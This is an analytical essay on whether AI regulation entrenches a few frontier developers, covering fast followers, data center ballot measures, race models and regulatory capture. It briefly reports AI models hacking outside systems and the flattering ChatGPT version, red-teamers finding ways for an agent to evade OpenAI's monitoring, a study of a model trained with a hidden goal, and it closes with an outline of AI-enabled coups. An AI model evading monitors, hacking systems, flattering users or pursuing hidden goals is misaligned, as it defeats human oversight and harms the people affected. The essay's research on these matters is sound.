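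They also describe a feedback loop that railways never had. A developer with the best internal model can use it to build the next one faster, and might pull further ahead each time. Some evidence supports the first half of this loop. PitchBook reports that Anthropic merges more than 80% of its production code through Claude and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month by October 2026. But more code does not necessarily mean faster progress, and a challenger can use a rival's public model for the same purpose.

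Korinek and Vipra describe a market that was still competitive when they wrote. Sixteen developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. They worry that the market could still concentrate, because online platforms also went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before a few winners remained. A growing market could support more developers, but they thought it unclear whether demand or the cost of a frontier model would rise faster.

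### The case for fast followers

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that fast followers match the leaders a few months later for far less money, which limits how long any developer can charge monopoly prices.

Followers can do this partly because training gets cheaper. They cite an estimate from Epoch AI researchers that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. They compare this to railways, where the first railway could not have kept competitors out for long if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months.

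The other reason is the shape of the relationship between compute and performance. Researchers have found that it follows a power law, which can be written as

P = kCᵅ

where P is performance, C is training compute, and k and α are constants. When α is small, each improvement takes an enormous increase in compute. If α is 0.1, doubling performance takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much. This is hard on the leader and convenient for a follower, who gets 79% of the leader's performance with a tenth of the compute and 63% with a hundredth.

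The argument is persuasive about test scores but weaker about revenue, because customers may pay far more for a slightly better model. Suppose an AI agent has to complete 100 steps without a mistake. A model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes 61% of its tasks, while one that is right 99% of the time finishes 37%. Goldstein and Salib also cite a power law from a 2020 study of pretraining, though they argue that most progress now comes from a different method.

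Falling costs explain less of the followers' savings than the railway comparison suggests. If costs halve every eight months, a company that waits six months saves about 40%, and it must wait more than two years to save 90%. DeepSeek's V3, Goldstein and Salib's main example, cost just over $5 million to train and outperformed GPT-4, which had cost over $100 million. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, long enough for costs to fall about sixfold. The rest of the twentyfold difference must have come from other sources, such as DeepSeek's own engineering and what it learned from competitors.

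Total budgets are better evidence than the price of one training run. According to Denain and Wu, Zhipu spent $216 million on compute for research and development over a year and MiniMax spent $141 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. If followers save money by skipping experiments that the leaders have already done, final training runs should take up a larger share of their budgets. That was true of MiniMax but not clearly of Zhipu, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, so it is uncertain how followers manage to spend so much less.

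### Does having more users help?

A developer with a popular model could train the next version on what users type, so popularity could make its models better. Goldstein and Salib think this matters little now. The main way to improve a model today is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Progress depends on the quality of these problems, which engineers can build without users. Too much training on users' approval can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of ChatGPT became excessively flattering.

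Users can still become tied to a model in another way, by gradually learning its strengths and failures. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a business that builds a product on one developer's model. Some of what the business learns is useless with a different model, so switching becomes more expensive over time. The paper is theoretical and does not measure the size of the effect. PitchBook similarly judges that open-weight models have narrowed the benchmark gap with Anthropic but have not matched the integration and support that keep its customers who pay more than $1 million a year.

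Goldstein and Salib would leave the market alone even if it became concentrated. They rely on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who showed that innovation is fastest when companies face enough competition to make them work but not so much that they can't profit from an invention. A few leaders who earn high profits for a few months, until followers catch up, might be close to that ideal, though this assumes that followers stay free to catch up.

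### Who was right by late 2026?

Goldstein and Salib's account fits the evidence on capability and price. The lead keeps changing. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable was ahead on software engineering, and by October Claude Opus 5.5 had drawn level overall. According to Epoch AI, the price of a fixed level of performance has been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. The best open-weight models were two to seven months behind the leading models, depending on the measure. If the feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe were already decisive, that gap should have been growing, though the leaders' unreleased models might be further ahead.

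Nearly all business spending on model access goes to three developers, so revenue looks much closer to Korinek and Vipra's forecast. Goldstein and Salib are right that a leader can charge a high price only for what followers can't yet do. But a company that stays a few months ahead always has something new to charge for, and many customers seem willing to pay for it.

Their comparison of costs with revenue also looks too optimistic. They weigh a training cost of perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5 against more than $13 billion in expected revenue for OpenAI in 2025, and conclude that fixed costs do not keep competitors out. If final training runs still use about a tenth of research and development compute, a $1 billion run implies about $10 billion in fixed costs, most of that revenue.

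High compute costs seem to limit how many companies can compete at the frontier, but the quality of their models, rather than how much compute they have, determines which one leads. Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates, yet it now has the largest share of business spending. Google had far more money than either company when those two were founded, but it has since lost market share.

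The supply of open-weight models has also become less certain. Goldstein and Salib list Meta among the companies that provide them, but Xu and colleagues note that Meta released its 2026 model, Muse Spark, without downloadable weights. For now, Amazon and several Chinese developers are supplying open-weight models in Meta's place.

### Backlash reaches the data centers

Rules that limit compute could affect concentration much more than paperwork does. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict data center construction, by CNBC's count, and only one town voted in favor of data centers, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) puts the number of states at 13. In Ohio, all ten cities and villages where the group Conserve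 Ohio backed a restriction adopted it, several with more than 70% of the vote.

These votes are the clearest case of public backlash producing AI rules, because voters made the rules themselves. Most of their complaints were not about AI's abilities. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution.

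Statewide limits may follow. Ruddock reports that the governors-elect of Georgia and Maine, Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree, have called for a pause in data center construction. Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa urged the outgoing governor to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet. Democrats also won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity companies, after data centers' effect on utility bills became a campaign issue.

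A ban in one town barely reduces the supply of compute, since a developer can usually build in the next county. A statewide pause in Georgia or Texas would be more serious because companies are building so much there.

### Do limits on new sites protect the owners of old ones?

A ban on new data centers normally leaves existing ones running. This kind of exemption is called grandfathering, and economists have studied it mainly in environmental law. Robert Stavins (2006), in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, explains why legislators like it. Building a new plant to a high standard is often cheaper than refitting an old one, and changing the rules for investments already made seems unfair. The owners of existing plants can also lobby, while many future owners don't yet know they will be affected.

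The drawback is that old plants become more valuable. Stavins describes how strict standards for new power plants and cars encouraged people to keep old, dirty ones longer, which could even increase pollution for a time. Owners of existing plants also faced less competition from new ones.

Grandfathering could protect a data center long after its original servers are outdated. Servers account for 60% of the cost of owning a large data center, according to Epoch AI, and they become outdated within a few years, but the building, permits and power connection last much longer. If the law lets an owner install newer, more efficient chips in an exempt building, the owner can keep adding computing power while competitors look for sites.

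Most of the benefit of a construction ban would go to companies that own data centers, which are often not the leading AI developers. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX under a contract that either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm InterCapital. If data centers became scarce, SpaceX could demand a higher price or keep the chips for its own models. Google is the leading developer best placed to gain, because it owns many data centers and designs its own chips. A ban might therefore strengthen Google at the expense of the other two leaders.

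The leaders also have the most to lose because they plan to grow fastest. If a company wants g times as much capacity in a year, a share of 1 − 1/g has to come from capacity it doesn't have yet. Using growth in compute spending as a rough guide, that share is 75% for Anthropic and 67% for OpenAI, compared with 50% for a follower that only wants to double. InterCapital lists agreements that would give Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, that is more than $320 billion worth of data centers, many of which don't exist yet.

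A newcomer needs new capacity for everything it does. It could rent space in an existing data center, but it would have to bid against companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Limits on construction would therefore probably slow the leaders' growth and make it harder for American newcomers to start. Efficient followers would suffer less, especially Chinese ones, whose data centers are mostly outside the control of American voters.

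If limits stopped the race to spend, they could even help challengers. Much of the cost of staying at the frontier comes from matching competitors whose budgets triple or quadruple every year. If nobody could expand that quickly, fixed costs would rise more slowly and the market might support more firms. This would work only if scarcity did not raise the price of existing compute enough to cancel the savings.

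Legislators can avoid grandfathering with rules that raise costs at old and new sites alike. In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centers that costs the state a projected $3.3 billion. If the change applied to new equipment at all sites, it would make compute more expensive for everyone without making existing sites scarce. Higher electricity rates for all large data centers would have a similar effect.

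### Which rules could rival compute?

The table applies the entry model to a challenger with fixed costs of $1 billion a year. It assumes that all firms have the same costs, the market does not grow, and each firm releases one new model a year. It also counts everything a company spends while waiting for approval as wasted, which overstates the cost of delay.

| Change | Added fixed cost ($ million a year) | Fall in n + 1 (%) |
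|---|---|---|
| Three states' disclosure laws | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Two-month wait for approval | 167 | 7 |
| Scarcity raises compute prices by 25% | 250 | 11 |
| Six-month wait for approval | 500 | 18 |
| Fixed costs triple | 2,000 | 42 |

If a market has room for exactly five firms, n + 1 has to fall by 17% before there is room for only four. Disclosure laws would reduce it by far less, even if they cost ten times the estimate, but a six-month wait for approval would reduce it enough. The 25% price rise is only an illustration, and the table leaves out the resulting increase in the cost of serving customers.

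Delay also gives the leading developers more time to sell their newest capabilities without close competition. Restrictions on open-weight models could remove that competition altogether without raising anyone's compliance costs.

The high cost of compute already keeps the number of leading developers small, and fast followers are the main limit on what those leaders can charge. Rules that stop or delay followers are therefore the most likely to entrench the leaders. A disclosure law that exempts most followers does not stop or delay them.

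## Are fewer AI developers easier to oversee?

Some people would accept entrenchment for the sake of safety. If strict rules left only three frontier developers, they argue, inspectors would have fewer companies to watch, and the companies would face less pressure to race and could agree on precautions more easily.

### How many developers can inspectors watch?

The closest outside supervision so far is at Anthropic and OpenAI, and it is voluntary. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently,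 though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The developers chose these evaluators, which limits the evaluators' independence.

This kind of access can reveal problems that a published safety framework would not. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors those runs for its most capable models.

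Repeating that test at thirty developers would take 180 weeks of work, about what four people do in a year. Permanent teams would be harder to provide. Placing six evaluators at each of thirty developers would require 180 people who understand frontier training and don't work for a developer. The shortage would be of qualified people rather than money, since at $400,000 each the evaluators would cost $72 million a year, less than Anthropic spends on compute in a day.

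Bank regulators in the United States cope with this shortage by keeping examiners permanently at the largest banks and visiting the others every 12 or 18 months. They oversee thousands of banks this way, and an AI regulator could do the same with dozens of developers.

Companies can also report their own failures. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company reported the incident to the EU's AI Office. A regulator can read such reports from dozens of companies, but it depends on the companies to notice problems and admit them.

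Close inspection costs less when there are fewer developers, but a regulator could probably inspect many more than three. Location is a bigger obstacle, because American inspectors have no right to enter Moonshot's offices in China, and having fewer American developers wouldn't change that.

### Do more developers race harder?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

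A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If both choose the same safety level s, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that reduces its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning is worth s more than losing, so the team gains 0.01s on average. But half the time it would have won anyway, and then the cut only raises the risk of disaster by one percentage point, which lowers its average payoff by 0.005. A team benefits from cutting safety as long as s is above 0.5, so both teams settle at 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

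With three teams, each would win only a third of the time without cutting safety, so a team loses less by cutting it, and s falls to a third. In general, when nobody knows anyone's capability, s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas. The second column uses the values above. In the last two columns, skill matters more (µ = 4) and the teams are less hostile (e = 0.5).

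| Teams | Fierce race, nobody knows any capability (%) | Milder race, each team knows only its own (%) | Milder race, every team knows all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 4.7 | 12 |
| 3 | 67 | 3.1 | 17 |
| 5 | 80 | 4.0 | 27 |
| 10 | 90 | 34 | 44 |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is the third column, where three teams are safer than two. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and adding a team makes it less likely that a weak one wins. With ten teams, the extra competition outweighs this benefit.

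### Does the model fit today's companies?

Frontier developers know roughly how good their rivals' public models are, so the last column fits them best. The leading team then needs only enough of an advantage to beat the second, and its safety equals its lead divided by e. A team with a small lead can take few precautions without falling behind. This result is worrying because the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI have been nearly equal.

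It also means that, once the teams' capabilities are known, removing any team below the top two would not change the leader's choice. Risk rises with the number of teams in the last column only because a larger field is more likely to contain two strong teams with similar capabilities. A rule that drove out struggling challengers but left Anthropic and OpenAI evenly matched would not reduce the pressure on either.

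The assumption of a single winner is less realistic. An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks so quickly that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. If a follower can match the leader in a few months, a company loses much less by finishing second than the model assumes, and has less reason to sacrifice safety. The assumption would become more realistic if AI began to improve itself so fast that nobody could catch up with the leader.

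Developers behind the leader also pose a danger. One in fifth place could release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

Some evidence suggests that even the leading AI developers face pressure to cut corners. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. The industry already had only three leaders when, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

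Later models give some support to the case for fewer developers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more companies moves resources toward speed and raises the risk of catastrophe, so consolidation can sometimes make society better off. But the total isn't fixed in practice. If a rule removed challengers and investors gave their money to the leaders instead, each leader would have more to spend. In the model, more resources per company always bring powerful AI sooner.

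Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can also make companies too slow to release products. A company may release a product too early because it wants to be first, or delay it to learn from a rival's mistakes.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, suggests that secrecy matters as much as the number of labs. In this model, each lab gains from being early but bears only part of the risk it creates. Adding labs makes each one race harder, provided that the industry's total risk doesn't depend on the number of labs when all devote the same share of resources to research. With illustrative numbers, three racing labs pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on that share. If every lab instead published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all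 would slow to the same pace as under the rule. No real company publishes that much, and published discoveries could help attackers, but a rule against open publication could remove one thing that makes racing less worthwhile.

### Can a small group agree more easily?

A small group can agree quickly. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI) began with a conversation at a state dinner in late September 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted it, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed by September 29, about a week after the dinner.

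Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes four layers of controls in the one-page text. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

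The accord originally had no timetable. In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, 2026. They also promised to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting by then. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it has no penalties.

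The signers agreed easily partly because the accord required so little of them. Several already had safety teams and outside evaluators. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it would not slow the race. A small group may simply find it easy to agree on terms that suit all its members, and critics of an industry slowdown worry about the same thing.

The accord also leaves out important competitors. Amazon, which owns the leading American open-weight model, and Microsoft attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither signed. No Chinese developer is a party, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president rejected cooperation. Having fewer American developers would not bring Chinese developers such as Moonshot into the accord.

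Whether companies would keep a more demanding promise depends on what they can see and whom they trust. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before a definite point. This holds for any number of companies, because each one that stops knows the rest will see it and have a reason to follow. But if each is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may keep going until the disaster happens.

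The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to trust that all of them will honor an agreement. In the two-company version, if each company thinks the other is likely enough never to stop, every outcome is a race to disaster. Suppose a company thinks each rival has a 95% chance of honoring an agreement. The chance that all of them will is 90% with two rivals, but only 23% with 29. Embedded evaluators would help by detecting violations sooner, though Fudenberg and Koh find that faster detection can backfire when trust is moderate, because each company is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

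### Are a few large banks safer than many small ones?

Economists have studied a similar question in banking. In *Bank concentration, competition, and crises* (2006), Thorsten Beck, Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine examined 69 countries from 1980 to 1997. After accounting for differences in economic conditions, regulation and national institutions, they found that systemic banking crises were less likely in countries where the three largest banks held a larger share of all bank assets.

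The finding that concentration was associated with stability seems to support the case for fewer AI developers, but regulations and institutions that restrict competition were associated with more crises. The entrenchment claim is about concentration that comes from keeping competitors out.

The reason for the stability may not apply to AI either. In later work, the same economists found that concentrated systems tended to have larger, better-diversified banks. A bank that lends in every region can survive a bad harvest in one, but an AI developer with customers in every industry still depends on a few models, and a flaw in one model could affect all of those customers at once.

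John Boyd, Gianni De Nicolò and Abu Al Jalal (2006) reached a less favorable result in *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited*. They found that individual banks were closer to failure in more concentrated markets, both in the United States and in a sample of 134 countries. The two studies measure different things, and a country can have many weak banks without a systemic crisis. Both use data from before 2008, when the troubles of very large banks spread around the world.

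Large banks can also become too big to fail, meaning that a government will rescue them because their collapse would do too much damage. In 1984 the US government rescued Continental Illinois, one of the country's largest banks, and a senior regulator told Congress that it would not let the eleven largest fail. This implied guarantee was a form of entrenchment. Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw (*Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, 1990) found that the shares of banks thought to be protected rose by an average of 1.3% on the news, while other banks' shares fell.

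CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, warns that a monopolistic AI market could erode the government's power to protect national security if one provider became too big to fail. But it also accepts that a decentralized market would make it harder to control access to powerful AI and to coordinate on safety.

### Would a regulator dare to close one of three?

A regulator's strongest threat is to shut a company down, and that threat is less credible when customers have few alternatives. For example, after Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large international accounting firms remained. One of them, KPMG, admitted in 2005 to selling fraudulent tax shelters, but the US Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution in return for $456 million and other conditions. Many observers thought the department was reluctant to risk reducing the four firms to three.

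Anthropic receives more than half of business spending on model access, by Menlo Ventures' figures. If a regulator ordered it to withdraw all its models, that spending would have to move to competitors, which might not have enough compute to serve everyone. The government has some power, as the Fable 5 restriction showed, but Anthropic's customers could still use its older models at the time.

Each firm is also harder to judge when there are few others to compare it with. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), the economist Andrei Shleifer showed how a regulator can set a monopoly's prices by looking at the costs of similar firms elsewhere. Britain applies this idea to water companies, and its competition authority must consider whether a merger between them would make it harder for the regulator to compare companies.

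When there are only a few AI developers, a regulator has less to compare their claims about safety with. If two of three developers say that a test would take six months, the regulator can't easily tell whether they are exaggerating. If eight of twelve complete it in six weeks, the regulator can ask the other four why they need longer. The developers have to be similar enough to compare, so a dozen small app makers would not help.

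### Single points of failure

The main objection to deliberately limiting who may hold powerful AI is that it creates single points of failure, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). When many products depend on the same model, an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A more recent example of a single point of failure is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

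The strength of this objection depends on whom an accident would harm. Suppose each developer independently has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year. The chance of at least one accident is then about 6% with three developers and 45% with thirty. If an accident harms only the developer's own customers and the market is evenly divided, the expected share of customers harmed is 2% in both cases, but a single accident would affect a third of all customers with three developers and a thirtieth with thirty. Having more developers would then make accidents more frequent but smaller, and society can usually handle smaller accidents better.

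A developer's size is irrelevant to the risk of a disaster that harms everyone, such as an engineered pandemic. Thirty developers would be far more dangerous than three, unless competition or better oversight made each of them much safer. People who mainly fear this kind of disaster have a good reason to want fewer developers, even if the remaining ones charge high prices.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that limits on access could prevent such disasters for long, because the knowledge needed to build capable models spreads. They prefer to strengthen the defenses of possible targets, for example by finding and fixing software flaws. A government that relied on three companies to contain a dangerous capability might neglect those defenses, and a single theft of a model's weights could then put everyone at risk. Their objection applies to approval rules that exclude challengers and to bans on open-weight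 models, but not to disclosure laws such as SB 53, which don't restrict who may hold a model.

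## Do fewer AI developers capture regulators and gain too much power?

A regulator that oversees only three developers also depends on them for most of what it knows about frontier AI. Close contact could help the regulator find problems, or could gradually lead it to adopt the developers' point of view.

Economists' best-known theory of capture, from Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), holds that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Established firms most want control over entry, because it keeps the gains for themselves, whereas a cash subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

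Democracies allow this because a small group with a lot at stake organizes more easily than the public. Suppose a rule is worth $300 million a year to AI developers and costs 100 million customers $3 each. Few customers will study a rule that costs them so little. Suppose also that getting the rule takes $20 million of lobbying. If there are three equal developers, each gains $100 million from the rule, so any one of them would profit even if it paid for all the lobbying. With thirty equal developers, each would gain only $10 million and would prefer that somebody else pay. A trade association can collect money from many firms, but some will refuse to join.

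Stigler also saw a limit on the largest firms' influence, because small firms have political support too. Regulation therefore often treats small firms better than the market would. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas of 11.4% of their daily oil use and the largest only 3.8%. The exemptions in SB 53 similarly favor smaller developers. If only three large developers remained, there would be no small ones to lobby for such treatment.

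*George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, reviews the theory's well-known weaknesses. In one of his main tests, Stigler found that states in the 1930s set stricter weight limits for trucks where railroads carried freight over short distances, and so competed with trucks most directly. But those states may also have been more densely populated, which would make heavy trucks more dangerous. The theory also did not predict the deregulation of airlines and trucking a few years after it was published. In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman described regulators as balancing the demands of several groups, including consumers. On that view, the number of developers matters less than whether any organized group opposes them.

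### How does the industry influence AI policy?

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024 about how the industry influences US rules on general-purpose AI. None of them worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in 9. They disagreed about how much it matters that staff move between government and industry, though some expected it to matter more once there were rules to interpret.

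Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Some experts worried that companies' voluntary safety policies would become the template for regulation, as largely happened with SB 53. With fewer developers, legislators have fewer approaches to compare.

Advocacy works best when companies agree. One expert called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence," because governments often defer to it. Three companies can reach a consensus much more easily than thirty.

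A small group of companies can also control information more easily. For example, OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. If only three companies have trained a frontier model, few outsiders can check what those companies tell a regulator. University researchers could help, but many depend on the industry for funding or computing power.

A smaller industry also has fewer jobs for officials who understand frontier AI, so they may be more reluctant to anger any one company. Former officials can be useful to developers. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, Cédric O, a former French official known for criticizing the technology industry, co-founded the developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. Mistral was a challenger, so developers other than the leaders can also gain influence through former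 officials.

These arguments fit the view in *Law Proofing the Future* that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. But most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy. Their main fear was weak regulation or none, as in the news coverage that Birhane and colleagues examined. Companies using AI policy against competitors came up in only three interviews, and one of those experts thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs billions of dollars.

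### Do rivals expose one another?

Competition can make capture harder. A rival developer has the expertise to recognize another company's failures and a commercial reason to publicize them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on centralizing AI development, lists the loss of such rivals as a disadvantage of having a single developer.

Frontier developers sometimes check one another. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon, which makes its own models, found a way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards. OpenAI's president and Anthropic have also paid for opposing political campaigns, so a legislator who hears from only one of them can easily find the other side's argument.

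But rivals have little reason to expose a weakness they share. If all three leaders had poor tests for biological risks, each might prefer to keep quiet. A fourth developer with a better test would gain by pointing this out, so a challenger can be useful to a regulator even if it has few customers.

### Boeing's inspectors

Boeing has only one major competitor in large airliners, Airbus. According to Good Morning America, Boeing's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), leaves part of the certification of new planes to manufacturers under a program that Congress mandated. Employees paid by Boeing do this work on the FAA's behalf.

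The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. The plane's MCAS software could push its nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. This happened on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames Boeing's engineering assumptions and secrecy. It also blames "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA," which it attributes to regulatory capture.

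Boeing knew of safety concerns that did not reach the FAA. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and described the condition as "catastrophic," according to a summary by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing withheld the result, and Business Jet Traveler reports that no rule required the company to share it. In 2016, an employee working on the FAA's behalf also raised concerns inside Boeing but did not report them to the agency.

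Even good information might not have kept the FAA from deferring to Boeing. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports the House finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing."

Capture was only one cause. Competition from Airbus also led Boeing to cut costs and try to keep to its schedule, so companies can still race when an industry has only two of them. Even independent inspectors might have missed what Boeing concealed.

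Regulators in other countries provided a check that the FAA did not. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash, and the European Union followed a day later. The FAA waited three days. If Congress replaced state AI laws with one federal regulator, that would remove some of the officials who could act when the regulator was too close to the companies.

### Bank examiners

Bank examiners are government employees, so they do not have the Boeing inspectors' most obvious conflict of interest. But examiners stationed permanently at a large bank can still come to adopt its point of view.

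After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest US banks, asked the finance professor David Beim to review its performance. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) found that examiners were too deferential to banks and afraid to contradict their superiors. They needed banks' cooperation to get information, which discouraged confrontation. The search for internal consensus also weakened their findings. One employee told Beim they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. The report recommended hiring people who would speak up and making it safe to do so.

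A later dispute suggests that this was difficult. In 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, to examine Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and secretly recorded her superiors pressing for a softer conclusion. The New York Fed fired her after seven months but denied that the finding was the reason. A court dismissed her lawsuit.

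Both episodes concern an examiner's relationship with their own managers as much as with the bank. An AI regulator could have excellent inspectors at every developer and still fail if the inspectors' supervisors preferred to avoid conflict.

### Evaluators who need a company's permission

The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work for separate organizations, unlike Boeing's inspectors, but they have less power than bank examiners because they are there by agreement with the company. An evaluator may worry that publishing harsh findings will lead to a loss of access. With three leading developers, losing one agreement could cut an evaluator off from a third of the companies it studies.

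The kind of access evaluators have also matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model as a customer would, did not. An honest evaluator with too little access might therefore report that it had found nothing wrong.

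Customers may not make up for weak evaluation. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a company that must meet a visible standard, such as publishing documentation, and separately decides how much to spend on preventing harm. The company's fines depend on evidence that it partly controls. In the paper's example, the AI system has a 60% chance of causing harm if the company does nothing to prevent it. The table shows the result under different conditions.

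| Conditions | Chance of harm (%) |
|---|---|
| Customers can't easily switch; no independent audits | 37 |
| Customers can switch more easily; no independent audits | 27 |
| Customers can switch more easily; strong independent audits | 0 |

The company meets the visible standard in every case. By the model's formulas, audits that strong would also eliminate the chance of harm if customers could not easily switch. The figures are illustrative, but they suggest that independent audits are especially valuable in a concentrated industry, where unhappy customers have few alternatives.

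### Could a small group use AI to seize power?

So far the danger has been that companies might weaken the rules. A more extreme worry is that someone with control of advanced AI could overthrow the government that makes them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who seizes power today needs help from many people, including soldiers and officials, and their refusal can stop a coup.
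2. AI could eventually do much of their work, so a leader would no longer need their consent.
3. Whoever controls an AI system's training could make it loyal to one person. A head of state might demand this openly, or a few people at a developer might do it secretly.
4. If AI automates AI research, one project could pull far ahead. A few people might then have exclusive access to the best systems for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning.
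5. They could use those systems to take control of a country, and would need little public cooperation to keep it.

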